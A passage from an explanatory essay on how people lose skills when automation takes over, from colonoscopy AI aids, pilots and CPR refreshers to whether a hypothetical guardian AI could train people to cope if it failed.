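Research on desirable difficulties supports part of his argument, but few chatbot trials involved children this young. A ban prevents the harm from children getting answers from a chatbot in class, but it also rules out uses that might help, such as a tutor that gives hints under a teacher's supervision. The ban has less effect on homework, because a child with a phone can still use a chatbot unsupervised at home.

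Fudenberg and Levine favour staged access, in which people first learn to do the work themselves and then get AI. New York's rule resembles this, but it uses age as a stand-in for skill. A ninth grader just starting algebra can use AI, while a seventh grader who reads well can't use it even for work she has already mastered. A school could instead open access one skill at a time, after the student passes an unaided test. That would need far more testing than an age limit, and no trial has compared the two approaches.

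## How trained people lose skills, and what practice keeps them

Requiring people to learn to do a task themselves before they use AI for it protects their skill only if the skill lasts once they stop practicing. The evidence on this comes mainly from hospitals, airlines and older experiments on forgetting, and much of it concerns automation far simpler than a chatbot.

### Colonoscopy before and after an AI aid

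*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish clinics that introduced an AI aid in late 2021. The aid marks suspected polyps on screen while the doctor examines the bowel. Hospitals judge this work by the adenoma detection rate, the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma. Doctors with higher rates prevent more bowel cancer.

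The clinics were taking part in a randomised trial, so the aid switched on automatically on some days and stayed off on others. Budzyń and colleagues compared colonoscopies from the three months before the aid arrived with those done without it in the three months after. They left out each clinic's first 100 colonoscopies after the aid arrived, to give doctors time to get used to it. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had nearly 28 years' experience on average.

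| Period | AI aid | Colonoscopies | Found an adenoma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | Not yet introduced | 795 | 28.4% |
| After | Off | 648 | 22.4% |
| After | On | 734 | 25.3% |

The 6-point fall in unaided detection has a 95% interval from 1.6 to 10.5 points, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. Detection rates fell at all four clinics, and only four of the doctors improved.

The study had no comparison clinics without the aid, so another change that winter could also have lowered the rate. Detection rates do change for other reasons. AGA's *AI colonoscopy tool boosts adenoma detection in VA network, study finds* summarises a study of more than 334,000 colonoscopies in the US veterans' health system, in which rates rose by 4 percentage points at sites that adopted an AI aid and fell slightly at sites that did not.

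### Did the patients change, or the doctors?

Patients in the second period were slightly younger (median age 59, down from 62) and more often men (45%, up from 38%). Older people and men have more adenomas, so the age difference would lower the detection rate and the sex difference would raise it. When Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for both, the odds of finding an adenoma were 31% lower after the aid arrived, close to the unadjusted 30%. Age and sex therefore explain almost none of the fall.

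Unmeasured differences could explain more. Poland suspended its bowel-cancer screening programme on 1 January 2022, in the middle of the second period. This let the clinics take more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of diagnostic colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382. The reason for the examination is unknown for more than a third of all patients. Zhou, a Stanford gastroenterologist, argues in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (2025) that some confounding probably remains. She adds that it is unclear whether the patients examined without AI in the second period were chosen purely at random.

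The results with the aid switched on also suggest that the patients may have changed. Doctors using the aid found adenomas in 25.3% of colonoscopies, no more than they had found before they had it. In an earlier randomised trial, the same device raised detection by about 20% in relative terms. If the doctors were as skilled as before, and their unaided rate was 22.4% only because the new patients had fewer adenomas, the aid should have raised that rate to about 27%, which is not far from the observed 25.3%.

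Budzyń and colleagues interpret the same figures differently. If using the aid makes doctors worse without it, randomised trials that compare aided with unaided doctors may exaggerate how much AI helps, because the unaided doctors are below their usual standard. Both interpretations fit the figures. Comparison with clinics that never received the aid could have shown which is right, because a change in patients across Poland would have affected those clinics too.

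Another possibility is regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually high scores to be followed by more ordinary ones. The clinic with the highest starting rate, 39.7%, had the largest fall, about 12 percentage points. Budzyń and colleagues accept that regression could explain the large falls at the clinics that started high.

Critics also point out that Budzyń and colleagues had no record of how long doctors took to withdraw the instrument. Doctors look for polyps mainly during withdrawal, and those who hurry tend to find fewer, so Zhou considers this an important gap. According to Centrum.cz's *Lékaři s AI přehlédli 22 % nádorových lézí*, a Czech news report, Romańczyk has said that the team could not tell whether doctors saw less without the aid or examined patients differently.

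That distinction affects whether "deskilling" is the right word. The doctors still did almost half of their colonoscopies without the aid during the second period, so they seem unlikely to have forgotten how to spot an adenoma. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that doctors who come to rely on AI may be less motivated and less focused when it is off. The effect on patients would be the same, but a doctor who has stopped concentrating needs a different remedy from one who has lost the ability.

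The third objection is that two other outcomes in the study, the number of adenomas per colonoscopy and the detection of advanced adenomas, did not significantly decline. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* finds this hard to reconcile with a real loss of skill. The objection is weak for adenomas per colonoscopy, which fell 20%, from 0.54 to 0.43. That relative drop is about as large as the one in the detection rate, but the estimate was less precise (p = 0.071).

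Advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, stayed level at 0.062 and 0.063 per colonoscopy. But they are so rare that the study could not have reliably detected a 20% fall. Doctors may have missed mainly small growths, which would matter less to patients.

van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in a letter with the same title as the study, argue that doctors may be reallocating skill. With an aid that finds polyps, a doctor might spend less effort scanning each image and more on exposing the whole bowel lining. They consider this unsafe only if hospitals fail to preserve the abilities doctors need when AI is absent or wrong, so they recommend scheduled practice with the AI switched off and separate audits of performance with and without it. The Polish doctors already had frequent AI-off days, however, and their rates fell anyway. If the aid did cause the fall, working without it on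 alternate days was not enough to prevent it.

In a reply printed with the letter, Budzyń, Romańczyk and their co-author Yuichi Mori describe the study as "hypothesis-generating" and call for rigorous trials. The reply does not address withdrawal times or the other outcomes.

### Later studies in Norway and Japan

Mori also worked on the most direct follow-up, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026). It followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies in three phases: before they had an AI aid, while they used it and after the researchers took it away. The researchers counted how often a doctor found a polyp at least 5 mm across, a measure that does not require a laboratory report.

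| Doctors | Before | With the aid | After removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 with 100 to 1,000 earlier colonoscopies | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 with more than 1,000 | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The aid helped the less experienced doctors while they had it. After adjusting for differences between patients, their unaided performance was about the same after the aid was removed as before it was introduced. The experienced doctors' rate changed little across the phases. But the margin of error is wide enough that a moderate loss could have gone undetected. For the experienced group, the data are compatible with a true rate after removal of about 23% to 31%.

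When they were tested, the Polish doctors were also still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped, so Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the effect may be temporary. In the last phase of the Norwegian study, most of the doctors did about 100 or more colonoscopies without AI. A doctor who did worse in the first ten could have recovered during the rest, and those ten would have barely lowered the average. The experienced doctors also found no more polyps with AI than without it, so they may never have relied on it much.

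A Japanese study is closer to the Polish one, because its clinic had the aid in half its examination rooms. Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (2025), in *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, followed detection for three years in 4,712 colonoscopies, half with the aid and half without. Doctors who had found adenomas in at least 25% of patients before the aid arrived kept improving in unaided procedures, while the others showed no significant change. Using AI part of the time therefore does not necessarily lower unaided detection.

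Doctors could have improved for other reasons over the three years, which could hide some harm caused by the aid. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial on the study, calls the result reassuring but cautions that it comes from a single hospital and that some of the researchers had developed the system.

*Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), a letter about the same data, raises the separate worry that the aid may distract doctors with trivial growths. Without it, they found larger adenomas more often and invasive cancers more than twice as often. But doctors rarely overlook an invasive cancer, so the difference may mean that sicker patients were examined without AI, even though the groups were matched.

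*Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer*, a review from September 2026, calls the deskilling evidence inconsistent. *Augmentation or erosion?*, another 2026 review, this one across medicine, found direct evidence of deskilling only in the Polish study. A fall in unaided detection is therefore plausible but unconfirmed, and the later studies show no sign that it lasts. In Lenharo's *Is AI ruining our skills?* (2026), Mori says "there is no established solution against deskilling right now".

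### What pilots keep and what they lose

Airlines have relied on automation with a human fallback for much longer than hospitals. Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, criticized this arrangement in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), which drew on industrial plants as well as aircraft. She argued that designers automate whatever they can and leave people to watch the machine and take over when it fails.

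Monitoring automation and taking over from it are both hard. After about half an hour, people can't keep their attention on a display where almost nothing happens. Taking over requires skills that the operator has stopped practising. It also usually happens when something has already gone wrong, so the operator needs to be better than average. Operators practise less often when the automation is more reliable, so Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems may need the largest investment in training.

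She also noticed that the people supervising automated plants in 1983 had mostly run them by hand earlier in their careers and could still draw on that experience, which their successors would lack. She suggested letting operators take manual control for a short time in each shift or, where that was impractical, giving them practice on a simulator. A simulator can't reproduce faults that nobody has foreseen, so she thought operators should also learn general strategies for dealing with the unexpected.

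The crash of Air France flight 447 in 2009 shows how little time a person may have to take over when automation disconnects. Ice blocked the sensors that measured airspeed, and the autopilot disconnected over the Atlantic. The aircraft stalled and hit the sea less than four and a half minutes later, killing all 228 people on board. French investigators found that the two co-pilots had had no training in flying by hand at high altitude with unreliable airspeed readings. The case therefore illustrates missing training at least as much as lost skill.

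Steve Casner, a research psychologist at NASA, and three colleagues tested which flying skills pilots keep when they work in automated cockpits (*The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, 2014). They had 16 airline pilots fly routine and unusual situations in a Boeing 747-400 simulator with different amounts of automation. They graded the flying and asked the pilots at intervals what they were thinking about.

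The pilots' instrument scanning and aircraft control were mostly intact, even though they said they rarely practised these skills. They had more trouble with the thinking that manual flight requires, such as keeping track of their position without a map display, working out the next navigational step and recognising that an instrument had failed. Pilots whose minds wandered less while the automation was flying tended to do better on these tasks. Pilots may therefore get some practice from supervising the automation if they keep following what it does, although people who daydream less may also be better at such tasks for other reasons.

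*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* describes this result as automation degrading cognitive skills. The study can't establish that by itself, because Casner and his colleagues had no earlier scores for these pilots and no comparison group that flew without automation. Some of the pilots may never have been good at navigating without a map. The study does show that a pilot can fly smoothly by hand and still be unable to manage the flight, so a test of handling alone would miss the weakness.

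Hand-flying skill can also fade. Haslbeck and Hoermann (2016) had 126 airline pilots fly a landing approach manually in a simulator and measured how far they strayed from the correct path. Long-haul pilots, who make far fewer landings than short-haul pilots, were less precise. Recent practice predicted precision better than total flying experience did. The two studies may be compatible, since a pilot can lose some precision and still control the aircraft acceptably.

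### How quickly skills fade

Psychologists use the term "skill decay" for the loss of a trained skill through disuse. Winfred Arthur and colleagues (1998) pooled 189 results from 53 studies in which people learned a task, stopped practising and took a test later. People tested right after training had lost almost nothing (0.01 standard deviations). After more than a year without practice, the average loss was 1.4 standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, the average person was then performing worse than about 92% of people had at the end of training.

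People lost more skill on cognitive tasks than on physical ones, and more on tasks that demanded accuracy than on those that demanded speed. They lost less when the later test resembled the conditions in which they had trained. The contrast between cognitive and physical tasks fits Casner's results and those of an experiment in which Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer (1971) taught beginners to fly by instruments in a simulator. Four months later, the beginners had forgotten much of the procedure but could still control the aircraft fairly well.

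One likely reason is that steering gives constant feedback. A pilot can see the plane drifting left and correct it, but may get no sign of having skipped a step in a procedure.

These averages come mostly from people who had only recently learned a task. Someone who keeps practising a task long after first getting it right forgets it more slowly, so a surgeon with 20 years' experience should lose much less in a year than a student who took a weekend course. The 1.4 SD figure is therefore a poor guide to how fast experts decline.

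A simple forgetting curve shows how the rate of loss affects when to practise:

share of the skill left = e^(−t ÷ S)

Here t is the time since the last practice, e is about 2.718, and S measures how slowly the skill fades. Suppose, with an invented figure, that S is 12 months for a nurse's resuscitation skills. She would keep 78% after three months, 61% after six and 37% after a year. If her hospital wants her to stay above 80%, the longest safe gap is:

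longest gap = S × ln(1 ÷ 0.8) = 12 × 0.223 = 2.7 months

If refreshers make the skill fade half as fast, raising S to 24 months, the next gap can be 5.4 months. This is one reason to practise often at first and less often later, much as spacing out study helps people learn something new.

Real forgetting usually slows down more than this curve allows. Hermann Ebbinghaus, the German psychologist who made the first systematic measurements, memorised lists of nonsense syllables in the 1880s and relearned them after different delays. His measure of what remained was 34% after one day, 25% after six days and 21% after 31 days. An exponential curve that fell to 34% in a day would be practically at zero within a week. A power curve fits much better:

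share left after t days = 34% × t^(−0.14)

This gives 26% after six days and 21% after 31. Ebbinghaus tested only himself, on meaningless material, and working skills fade much more slowly. But the shape of the curve implies that the first refresher should come early, because the steepest loss comes soon after training.

### Why relearning is faster

Ebbinghaus did not measure how many syllables he could recall. He measured how much time his earlier learning saved him when he learned the same list again:

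savings = (time to learn at first − time to relearn) ÷ time to learn at first

If a list took 20 minutes to learn and 15 to relearn, the savings, or reduction in learning time, were 25%. A person can fail a recall test completely and still relearn faster than a beginner, so a failed test does not prove that the earlier training left no lasting effect.

In the Bjorks' theory of memory, disuse makes a skill harder to call up but leaves its storage strength intact, so practice only has to restore access to it. This explains why an expert who performs badly after a long break needs less practice than a novice with the same score. The theory can't explain why some skills need more restoring than others.

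People can recover physical control skills very quickly. Fleishman and Parker (1962) trained people to track a target on a simulated radar display and tested them again 9 to 24 months later. They had lost very little skill, and most of what they had lost came back within minutes.

Skill at work that consists of many rules and steps may take longer to fade. Lenharo describes a 2018 study of accountants by Tapani Rinta-Kahila, an information-systems researcher in Helsinki. The accountants had relied on software for certain tasks for more than a decade. When they lost the software, they had forgotten how to do several routine parts of their job.

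Fast relearning is possible only for people who once had the skill, and how much it helps depends on how much time they have. Accountants can spend a few weeks with a manual, and a colonoscopy clinic can book fewer patients while its doctors readjust. A flight crew whose autopilot has just disconnected has to rely on what it can do immediately.

### Short, frequent practice in resuscitation

Some of the best evidence on how often people need refresher training comes from resuscitation, because the skill is vital, most staff rarely use it, and a training dummy can record every chest compression. The American Heart Association's certificates are valid for two years, but performance declines within months of a course.

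Anderson and colleagues (2019) randomly assigned health-care workers to practise CPR at different intervals, then tested them after a year. Performance counted as excellent if at least 90% of compressions had the right depth, at least 90% had the right speed, and at least 90% let the chest rise fully.

| Practice interval | People | Excellent after a year |
|---|---|---|
| Every month | 26 | 58% |
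| Every 3 months | 46 | 26% |
| Every 6 months | 47 | 21% |
| Every 12 months | 48 | 15% |

Monthly practice did clearly better than any other interval, though the 58% is imprecise because that group had only 26 people. People who practised monthly had also practised more in total and more recently, so the trial can't show whether the interval, the total amount or the recency of practice mattered. The trial's standard was also demanding, and someone who just misses it might still give useful compressions.

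Sullivan and colleagues (2015) measured how quickly nurses acted in a simulated cardiac arrest on the ward. Some had only the standard course, while others also had 15-minute practice sessions at work.

| Extra practice | Minutes of practice a year | Median time to first compression | Median time to first shock |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 33 seconds | 157 seconds |
| Every 6 months | 30 | 21 seconds | 138 seconds |
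| Every 3 months | 60 | 14 seconds | 115 seconds |
| Every 2 months | 90 | 13 seconds | 109 seconds |

Most of the improvement came with an hour of practice a year. Practicing every two months instead of every three saved only one more second before the first compression and six more before the first shock. The two trials support different practice intervals because they measured different things. Remembering what to do first apparently takes less practice to maintain than performing each compression correctly.

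Other professions can't simply copy either interval. Resuscitation is short, and a nurse practicing on a dummy can find out at once that her compressions are too shallow. A 15-minute session would not cover much of a lawyer's or a programmer's work, and few jobs have an equally clear standard. But employers can use the same method, testing people without help at several intervals and choosing the longest one at which they still perform well enough.

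### Rules and guidance on manual flying

Aviation regulators have long required pilots to practice some skills at set intervals. In the United States, an airline pilot must normally have made three take-offs and three landings in the previous 90 days. A pilot can meet this requirement while leaving nearly all the rest of each flight to the autopilot, so the rule does little to maintain the navigational thinking that Casner's pilots struggled with.

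In January 2013, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) warned airlines that constant use of automatic systems could reduce pilots' ability to recover an aircraft quickly from a dangerous state. Its safety alert followed an analysis of flight data that found an increase in manual handling errors. The FAA encouraged airlines to include manual flying in training and to let pilots fly by hand in suitable conditions, such as when workload was low. The European regulator issued similar advice the same year, and the FAA issued more guidance on manual flying in 2017 and 2022.

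The 2013 alert was a recommendation and set no minimum number of hours. In 2016, the US Department of Transportation's inspector general criticised the FAA for having no adequate way to check whether pilots were keeping up their manual skills. Without such a check, an airline's policy can encourage hand-flying while its pilots almost never do it.

Leaving the choice partly to pilots is reasonable because autopilots are usually more precise, and hand-flying in busy airspace adds work for both members of the crew. A simulator avoids the risk to passengers and lets pilots practise failures that would be too dangerous to create in the air. But simulator time is expensive, and pilots who know a test is coming are less likely to be surprised. The FAA's approach uses simulators for emergencies and suitable ordinary flights for routine practice.

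Casner's results suggest that what pilots practise by hand matters as much as how long they practise. Pilots who turn off the autopilot but still follow the computer's guidance on the display are practising steering, which people retain fairly well anyway. To practise the skills that fade, they would sometimes need to switch off the guidance and the map too, in a simulator or in good weather, and work out their position and next step themselves.

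### The Navy's return to the stars

The US Navy stopped teaching celestial navigation, then had to bring it back. In celestial navigation, sailors find a ship's position by using a sextant to measure the angles of the sun, moon or stars above the horizon. The US Naval Academy dropped its formal course in 1998, when satellite navigation was far more accurate and easier. The whole Navy had ended its training by 2006, according to a 2015 report in the Capital Gazette, an Annapolis newspaper. The Navy resumed teaching ships' navigators in 2011, and the academy brought the subject back in the 2015–16 academic year, partly because an enemy could jam or hack the satellite signals.

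Satellite navigation is accurate to a few metres. A navigator with a sextant can typically fix a ship's position only to within a mile or two, but that is enough to cross an ocean. A fallback skill can therefore be worth keeping even when it is much worse than the technology it replaces, as long as it is good enough to use when that technology fails.

The Navy could resume teaching celestial navigation fairly easily because the knowledge had survived elsewhere. International rules still required officers on merchant ships to learn it, the US Merchant Marine Academy still taught it, and the books and tables were still available. A skill that depends more on demonstration than on written methods would have been harder to recover after the last teachers had retired.

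The Capital Gazette reported that the Naval Academy's new teaching took about three hours, which is enough to explain the principles but not to make anyone fluent with a sextant. There appear to be no published results on how accurately those students could fix a position afterwards, or how much they remembered a few years later. The calculations and the order of the steps would probably fade first, judging by the evidence from pilots and resuscitation, so officers who never practised at sea might have to work from the manual again.

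## Whether a guardian AI could teach people to manage without it

The US Navy could bring back celestial navigation because merchant sailors had never stopped learning it. If everyone had depended on a guardian AI for two generations, there might be no such group left to learn from. People's ability to manage after a breakdown would then depend on what the guardian had taught them or let them practise.

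### What people would have to do

If a guardian AI had been running most of the systems that keep people alive and then stopped, enough people would have to grow and distribute food, treat water, generate electricity, care for the sick and keep some form of government working. They would need to do this only well enough to survive until they could build something better, even if they did it less well than the guardian had.

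Most people can't run a power station today and most would not need to learn, but the right skills have to exist in the right places and combinations. A water engineer is little use if nobody nearby can power the pumps or supply chlorine. Some skills also have to be ready immediately, because a hospital may need electricity within minutes, while a farmer may have months to relearn how to plan a season's planting.

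People who can run a waterworks without a guardian AI may still be defenceless against the threats it protected them from, such as an engineered pandemic or a hostile AI. Existing evidence on skills can help only with the more modest aim of teaching people to keep civilisation running.

### Enfeeblement

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, uses the word "enfeeblement" for the gradual loss of human ability under capable AI. In *Human Compatible* (2019), he estimates that people have spent about a trillion person-years learning what earlier generations knew and teaching it to later ones. They had to, because the knowledge needed to run a civilisation survived only in people's minds. If machines can hold that knowledge and act on it, people lose the main practical reason to learn it.

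Russell points to *The Machine Stops*, a 1909 story by E. M. Forster in which a vast machine meets the needs of people living underground. When it breaks down, nobody can repair it, because each specialist knows only one part. Russell thinks the remedy is mainly cultural and that people would have to value competence and autonomy for their own sake.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) gives an economic reason to expect that people would stop learning skills before AI replaced them. Training a person takes years and nobody can copy the resulting skill, whereas a company can copy an AI system for the cost of the computing power. Once a task looks likely to be automated, students have less reason to learn it and employers have less reason to teach it. This "anticipatory disinvestment", as the paper calls it, reinforces itself because a shortage of skilled people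 makes AI more necessary.

Much of this pressure comes from competition, since a firm that keeps people in charge may lose to one that doesn't. A guardian with enough resources could pay for training outside the market, much as governments pay for armies they hope never to use. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of scenarios like this one, points out that they assume uninterrupted progress in AI. A guardian's breakdown would interrupt that progress, so these scenarios are better at explaining how people might lose skills than at predicting how they would cope without the guardian.

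In *Deep Utopia* (2024), the philosopher Nick Bostrom imagines a world in which technology does everything better than people can. Even studying could become unnecessary if machines could put knowledge directly into the brain. Bostrom mainly asks what would give people purpose in such a world. One of his answers is that they can set themselves artificial goals, as golfers do when they agree not to carry the ball to the hole. People might keep up useful skills to give themselves this kind of goal.

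*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026), to which over 100 experts contributed, covers existing AI systems. According to Computer Weekly, it warns that relying on AI tools can weaken critical thinking and memory and encourage automation bias, the habit of trusting a machine's output too readily. Those effects would make people worse at work they can still do, but Russell is also concerned about people who never learned to do it.

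### What a guardian could do that today's tutors can't

A guardian could afford to tutor everyone. In *StudentBench*, an AI tutor that cost a few cents a session taught people about as much in an hour as a human tutor did. A guardian could also follow the same person for decades, learn how quickly they forget each skill and schedule practice to match. Students in the Taipei programming trial similarly got problems chosen to suit them, but only for five months.

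A guardian AI could also control when learners get help from AI. A student whose tutor withholds an answer can now ask another chatbot. If the guardian ran or supervised all the capable AI systems, it could prevent this, which no school can do. But if it refused help at the wrong time, the learner would have nowhere else to get it.

A guardian could also train people with realistic simulations. If it ran a town's water supply, it could accurately simulate the plant and let trainees practise handling hundreds of different faults. It would be less able to simulate its own breakdown, because it could probably prevent any failure it could predict.

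A guardian AI could teach people to manage without it only if people can learn from a system far more capable than they are. Chess and Go provide some evidence on this, since programs have been stronger than the best players in both games for years.

### Four grandmasters and AlphaZero

AlphaZero is a Google DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself, without studying human games. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, tried to find ideas in it that people did not have and teach them to four grandmasters. They worked in four steps:

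1. They searched AlphaZero's neural network for patterns of internal activity that went with particular plans, and looked for the simplest pattern that fitted each one.
2. They kept only patterns that contained something found in AlphaZero's games and missing from human games.
3. They tested whether another AI, with no knowledge of the idea, could learn it from examples, and dropped ideas that it could not learn.
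4. They used the remaining patterns to pick chess positions as puzzles, with AlphaZero's move as the correct answer.

Each grandmaster tried four puzzles on each of three or four ideas. They then saw AlphaZero's moves and calculations for those puzzles. After that, they tried new puzzles on the same ideas without seeing its answers. In one puzzle, AlphaZero moved a bishop to a square where it would tempt the opponent to attack it with a pawn. The bishop then retreated, but the pawn's advance had weakened the opponent's position enough to make a later queen sacrifice work. The grandmaster had moved the bishop directly to its final square.

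Schut and colleagues report percentages, which correspond to these numbers of puzzles:

| Grandmaster | Solved before the lesson | Solved after the lesson |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 16 |

Together, the four players solved 13 of 52 puzzles before the lesson and 24 of 52 after it. All four improved, though one did by only a single puzzle. Schut and colleagues describe no group that practised without seeing AlphaZero's answers, and the later puzzles may have been easier. The players could also have learned to guess that the answer would be an unusual move. They were tested only once after the lesson, so the results can't show how long any gain lasted.

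The lesson did not always work. One grandmaster found AlphaZero's move in a puzzle about giving up material for space, then missed its move in a new puzzle on the same idea. Players often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their notes but chose another, perhaps because familiar principles still seemed safer.

These were some of the best players in the world, and they could learn from examples without explanations because they already knew so much chess. A guardian would have to teach ordinary people. But it would mostly teach things that people had once known how to do, such as repairing a pump, and it could explain them in words.

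### Professional Go after AlphaGo

The evidence from Go covers far more people and a much longer period. In March 2016, another DeepMind program, AlphaGo, beat the former world champion Lee Sedol, and programs of similar strength became available over the next year or so. Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty*, examined 5.8 million moves that professionals made between 1950 and 2021. They used a program called KataGo to score each one:

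score = 100 − (chance of winning after KataGo's best move − chance of winning after the player's move)

If KataGo's move gives a 55% chance of winning and the player's move gives 52%, the player scores 97. The study covers only the first 60 moves, because players seem to have learned most from AI about the early part of the game.

Scores were fairly flat for 66 years, then rose sharply after 2016–17. Most moves improved by about 0.6 points on average, which adds up over the roughly 30 moves a player makes in the first 60. The first move in each game to create a never-before-seen sequence improved by about 1.1 points. These new moves had been about 0.6 points worse than other moves before AlphaGo, but were almost as good afterwards.

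Memorising the programs' moves can't explain the players' whole improvement. Shin and colleagues found that scores also rose where memory would be little use, such as on moves that differed from KataGo's choice and moves made just after an opponent had departed from KataGo's choice. Scores rose for moves 21 to 50 too, although 99% of games had reached a new sequence by move 21.

The study had no comparison group of professionals without access to these programs, so something else that changed around 2016 could have contributed. Shin and colleagues say it is unclear whether playing new moves caused the better decisions. But decisions improved suddenly after decades of little change, which makes a coincidence less likely. University at Albany's *AI Shapes Human Decision Making in Go* describes a second study, of nearly 750,000 moves, in which professionals made better decisions when they used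 strategies suggested by AI.

These results are some of the most encouraging for a guardian, because players normally have no AI help during professional games and their improvement lasted several years. Scientific American notes that players may not have improved enough to beat the programs consistently, but people would not need to match a guardian to live without it.

Go professionals also had strong reasons to learn, because they still played against other people and anyone who ignored the programs risked losing to someone who had studied them. Lee said after his defeat that AlphaGo had made him realise he must study Go more, but he retired in 2019 and gave the existence of an unbeatable opponent as a reason. People trained by a guardian AI would have even less reason to continue, because they might never have to manage without it.

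### Practising for something that may never happen

The longest tutor trial lasted only months, but a guardian AI might be in charge for longer than anyone's working life. Children who had never seen an adult do essential work without AI might respond very differently from today's students, and no existing trial can show how.

Other institutions have maintained rarely used skills for decades, though, including airlines that train pilots for emergencies most of them never face. A guardian could also run the missing trials by giving similar towns different amounts of unaided practice, testing residents every few years and adjusting the training. The trials would have to begin while people still had the skills, or the first results might come too late.

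A more serious problem is that people may not try if they expect the help to come back. The chess players who had a button for the best move pressed it more often as the weeks passed, even though they wanted to win games without it. Someone who expects the guardian to restart within the hour has even less reason to struggle with a failed pump, because waiting is easier.

Only a minority may need to be ready to manage without the AI, and a society can pay them, test them and replace those who fail. Pilots already have to pass regular checks to keep flying. Bostrom's artificial goals might help with some skills, since people sail, garden and keep bees for pleasure. Fewer people would probably practise sewage treatment for pleasure, so maintaining that skill would require pay or a legal duty. Pay can get people to attend drills, and the risk of failing a test gives them a reason to learn the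 skills.

A successful guardian would also make real emergencies rare, so trainees and eventually their teachers would have practised only in simulations. American nuclear-weapons designers have been in a similar position since the United States stopped underground testing in 1992. Gusterson (2005) describes how the laboratories used simulated tests to train new scientists to maintain weapons they could not detonate. Scheber (2025) argues that critical skills have atrophied, that the field depends too heavily on computer simulation, and that inexperienced designers need more experiments to develop judgement. Scheber was arguing for new warhead programmes, and so had a reason to stress the decline.

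*Nuclear Weapons* (2009), a report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits US agencies for Congress, gives an example of the risk. The National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains the warheads, planned a refurbishment of the B61 bomb on the assumption that computer analysis would be enough to design a component and that the component would then pass its physical test. Some tests failed, and the schedule had left no time for failures.

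But a town can practise on real systems in ways that weapons designers can't. Operators could run a waterworks by hand for a day while the storage tanks were full, with the guardian ready to step in if the water became unsafe. Simulation would be needed only for faults too dangerous to create on purpose. The hardest case to practise would be a simultaneous failure of power, water and communications across a whole country, because nobody could rehearse it fully without causing it.

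### Machines that people don't understand

A guardian might build power grids, medicines or crops that work better than anything people could design, for reasons no person can follow. Trained operators could then run the equipment only until something unusual happened. Even in chess, where the rules are fixed and both players can see the whole board, the grandmasters missed more than half of AlphaZero's moves after their lesson.

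People can safely use technology they don't understand largely because someone else can make or repair it. A driver can cross a country without knowing how an engine works, and a nurse can give a drug without knowing its chemistry. If a guardian AI failed, however, people might have been relying on that same AI to make the repairs.

A better reply is to limit what the guardian builds. Schut and colleagues dropped ideas that another AI couldn't learn from examples. A guardian could apply a similar test to essential equipment, with people as the learners. For example, it could install a new water system only after ordinary operators had learned to run and repair it without the AI's help. If they couldn't, it could keep an older system working alongside the new one. Either choice would be less efficient, and the competition Kulveit and colleagues describe would push firms and governments to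 stop funding it.

### Knowledge that teams hold

Even a good course for every operator might not be enough, because some knowledge exists only in groups of people who work together. In *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) argue that designing a nuclear weapon depends on "tacit" knowledge, which people can't write down. If designers stopped working and trained no successors, later engineers would have to reinvent part of the process.

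*Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, a newspaper article on the same research, gives the Soviet bomb as an example. In June 1945, the physicist Klaus Fuchs gave the Soviet Union a sketch, measurements and a detailed description of the American design. Stalin made copying it a top priority, but Soviet scientists still took four years, slightly longer than the Americans had taken to invent it. Britain also took longer than the original project, although several of its scientists had worked on the American bomb.

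Missing tacit knowledge was only one cause of the delay, since the Soviet Union also had to produce plutonium in a country devastated by war. MacKenzie and Spinardi accept that someone willing to take short cuts might build a crude device fairly quickly. Both countries succeeded, so missing tacit knowledge can slow people down without stopping them, although for a water supply a four-year delay would be as bad as failure.

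A more recent case is Fogbank, a material used in the W76 warhead. The NNSA needed to make it again in the 2000s. GAO found that the agency had kept few records of the process from the 1980s, that almost all the staff who knew it had retired or left, and that only a small pilot plant remained. The NNSA set aside two years to relearn the process in a new factory, but the factory opened about a year late. Problems with Fogbank cost $69 million, and the first refurbished warhead came a year behind schedule. GAO quotes the NNSA's conclusion from an earlier programme that the assumption "we did it before so we can do it again" is often wrong.

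The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation argues that the GAO report shows bad management rather than a lack of technical expertise. Both seem to have played a part. The agency had lost the knowledge, but it had recognised the danger in 2000, and steadier work at the pilot plant could have recovered more of it in time. Defense News reports a later finding that the NNSA also lacked the knowledge to make specialised materials other than Fogbank, because the recipes were poorly documented or staff rarely used the processes.

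Economists have studied the same problem in factories. A simple model treats an organisation's practical knowledge as something that builds up with production and fades without it:

knowledge this month = λ × knowledge last month + output this month

If λ, the monthly retention rate, is 1, the organisation forgets nothing. A factory that stops production keeps 89% of its knowledge after a year if λ is 0.99, and 28% if λ is 0.9.

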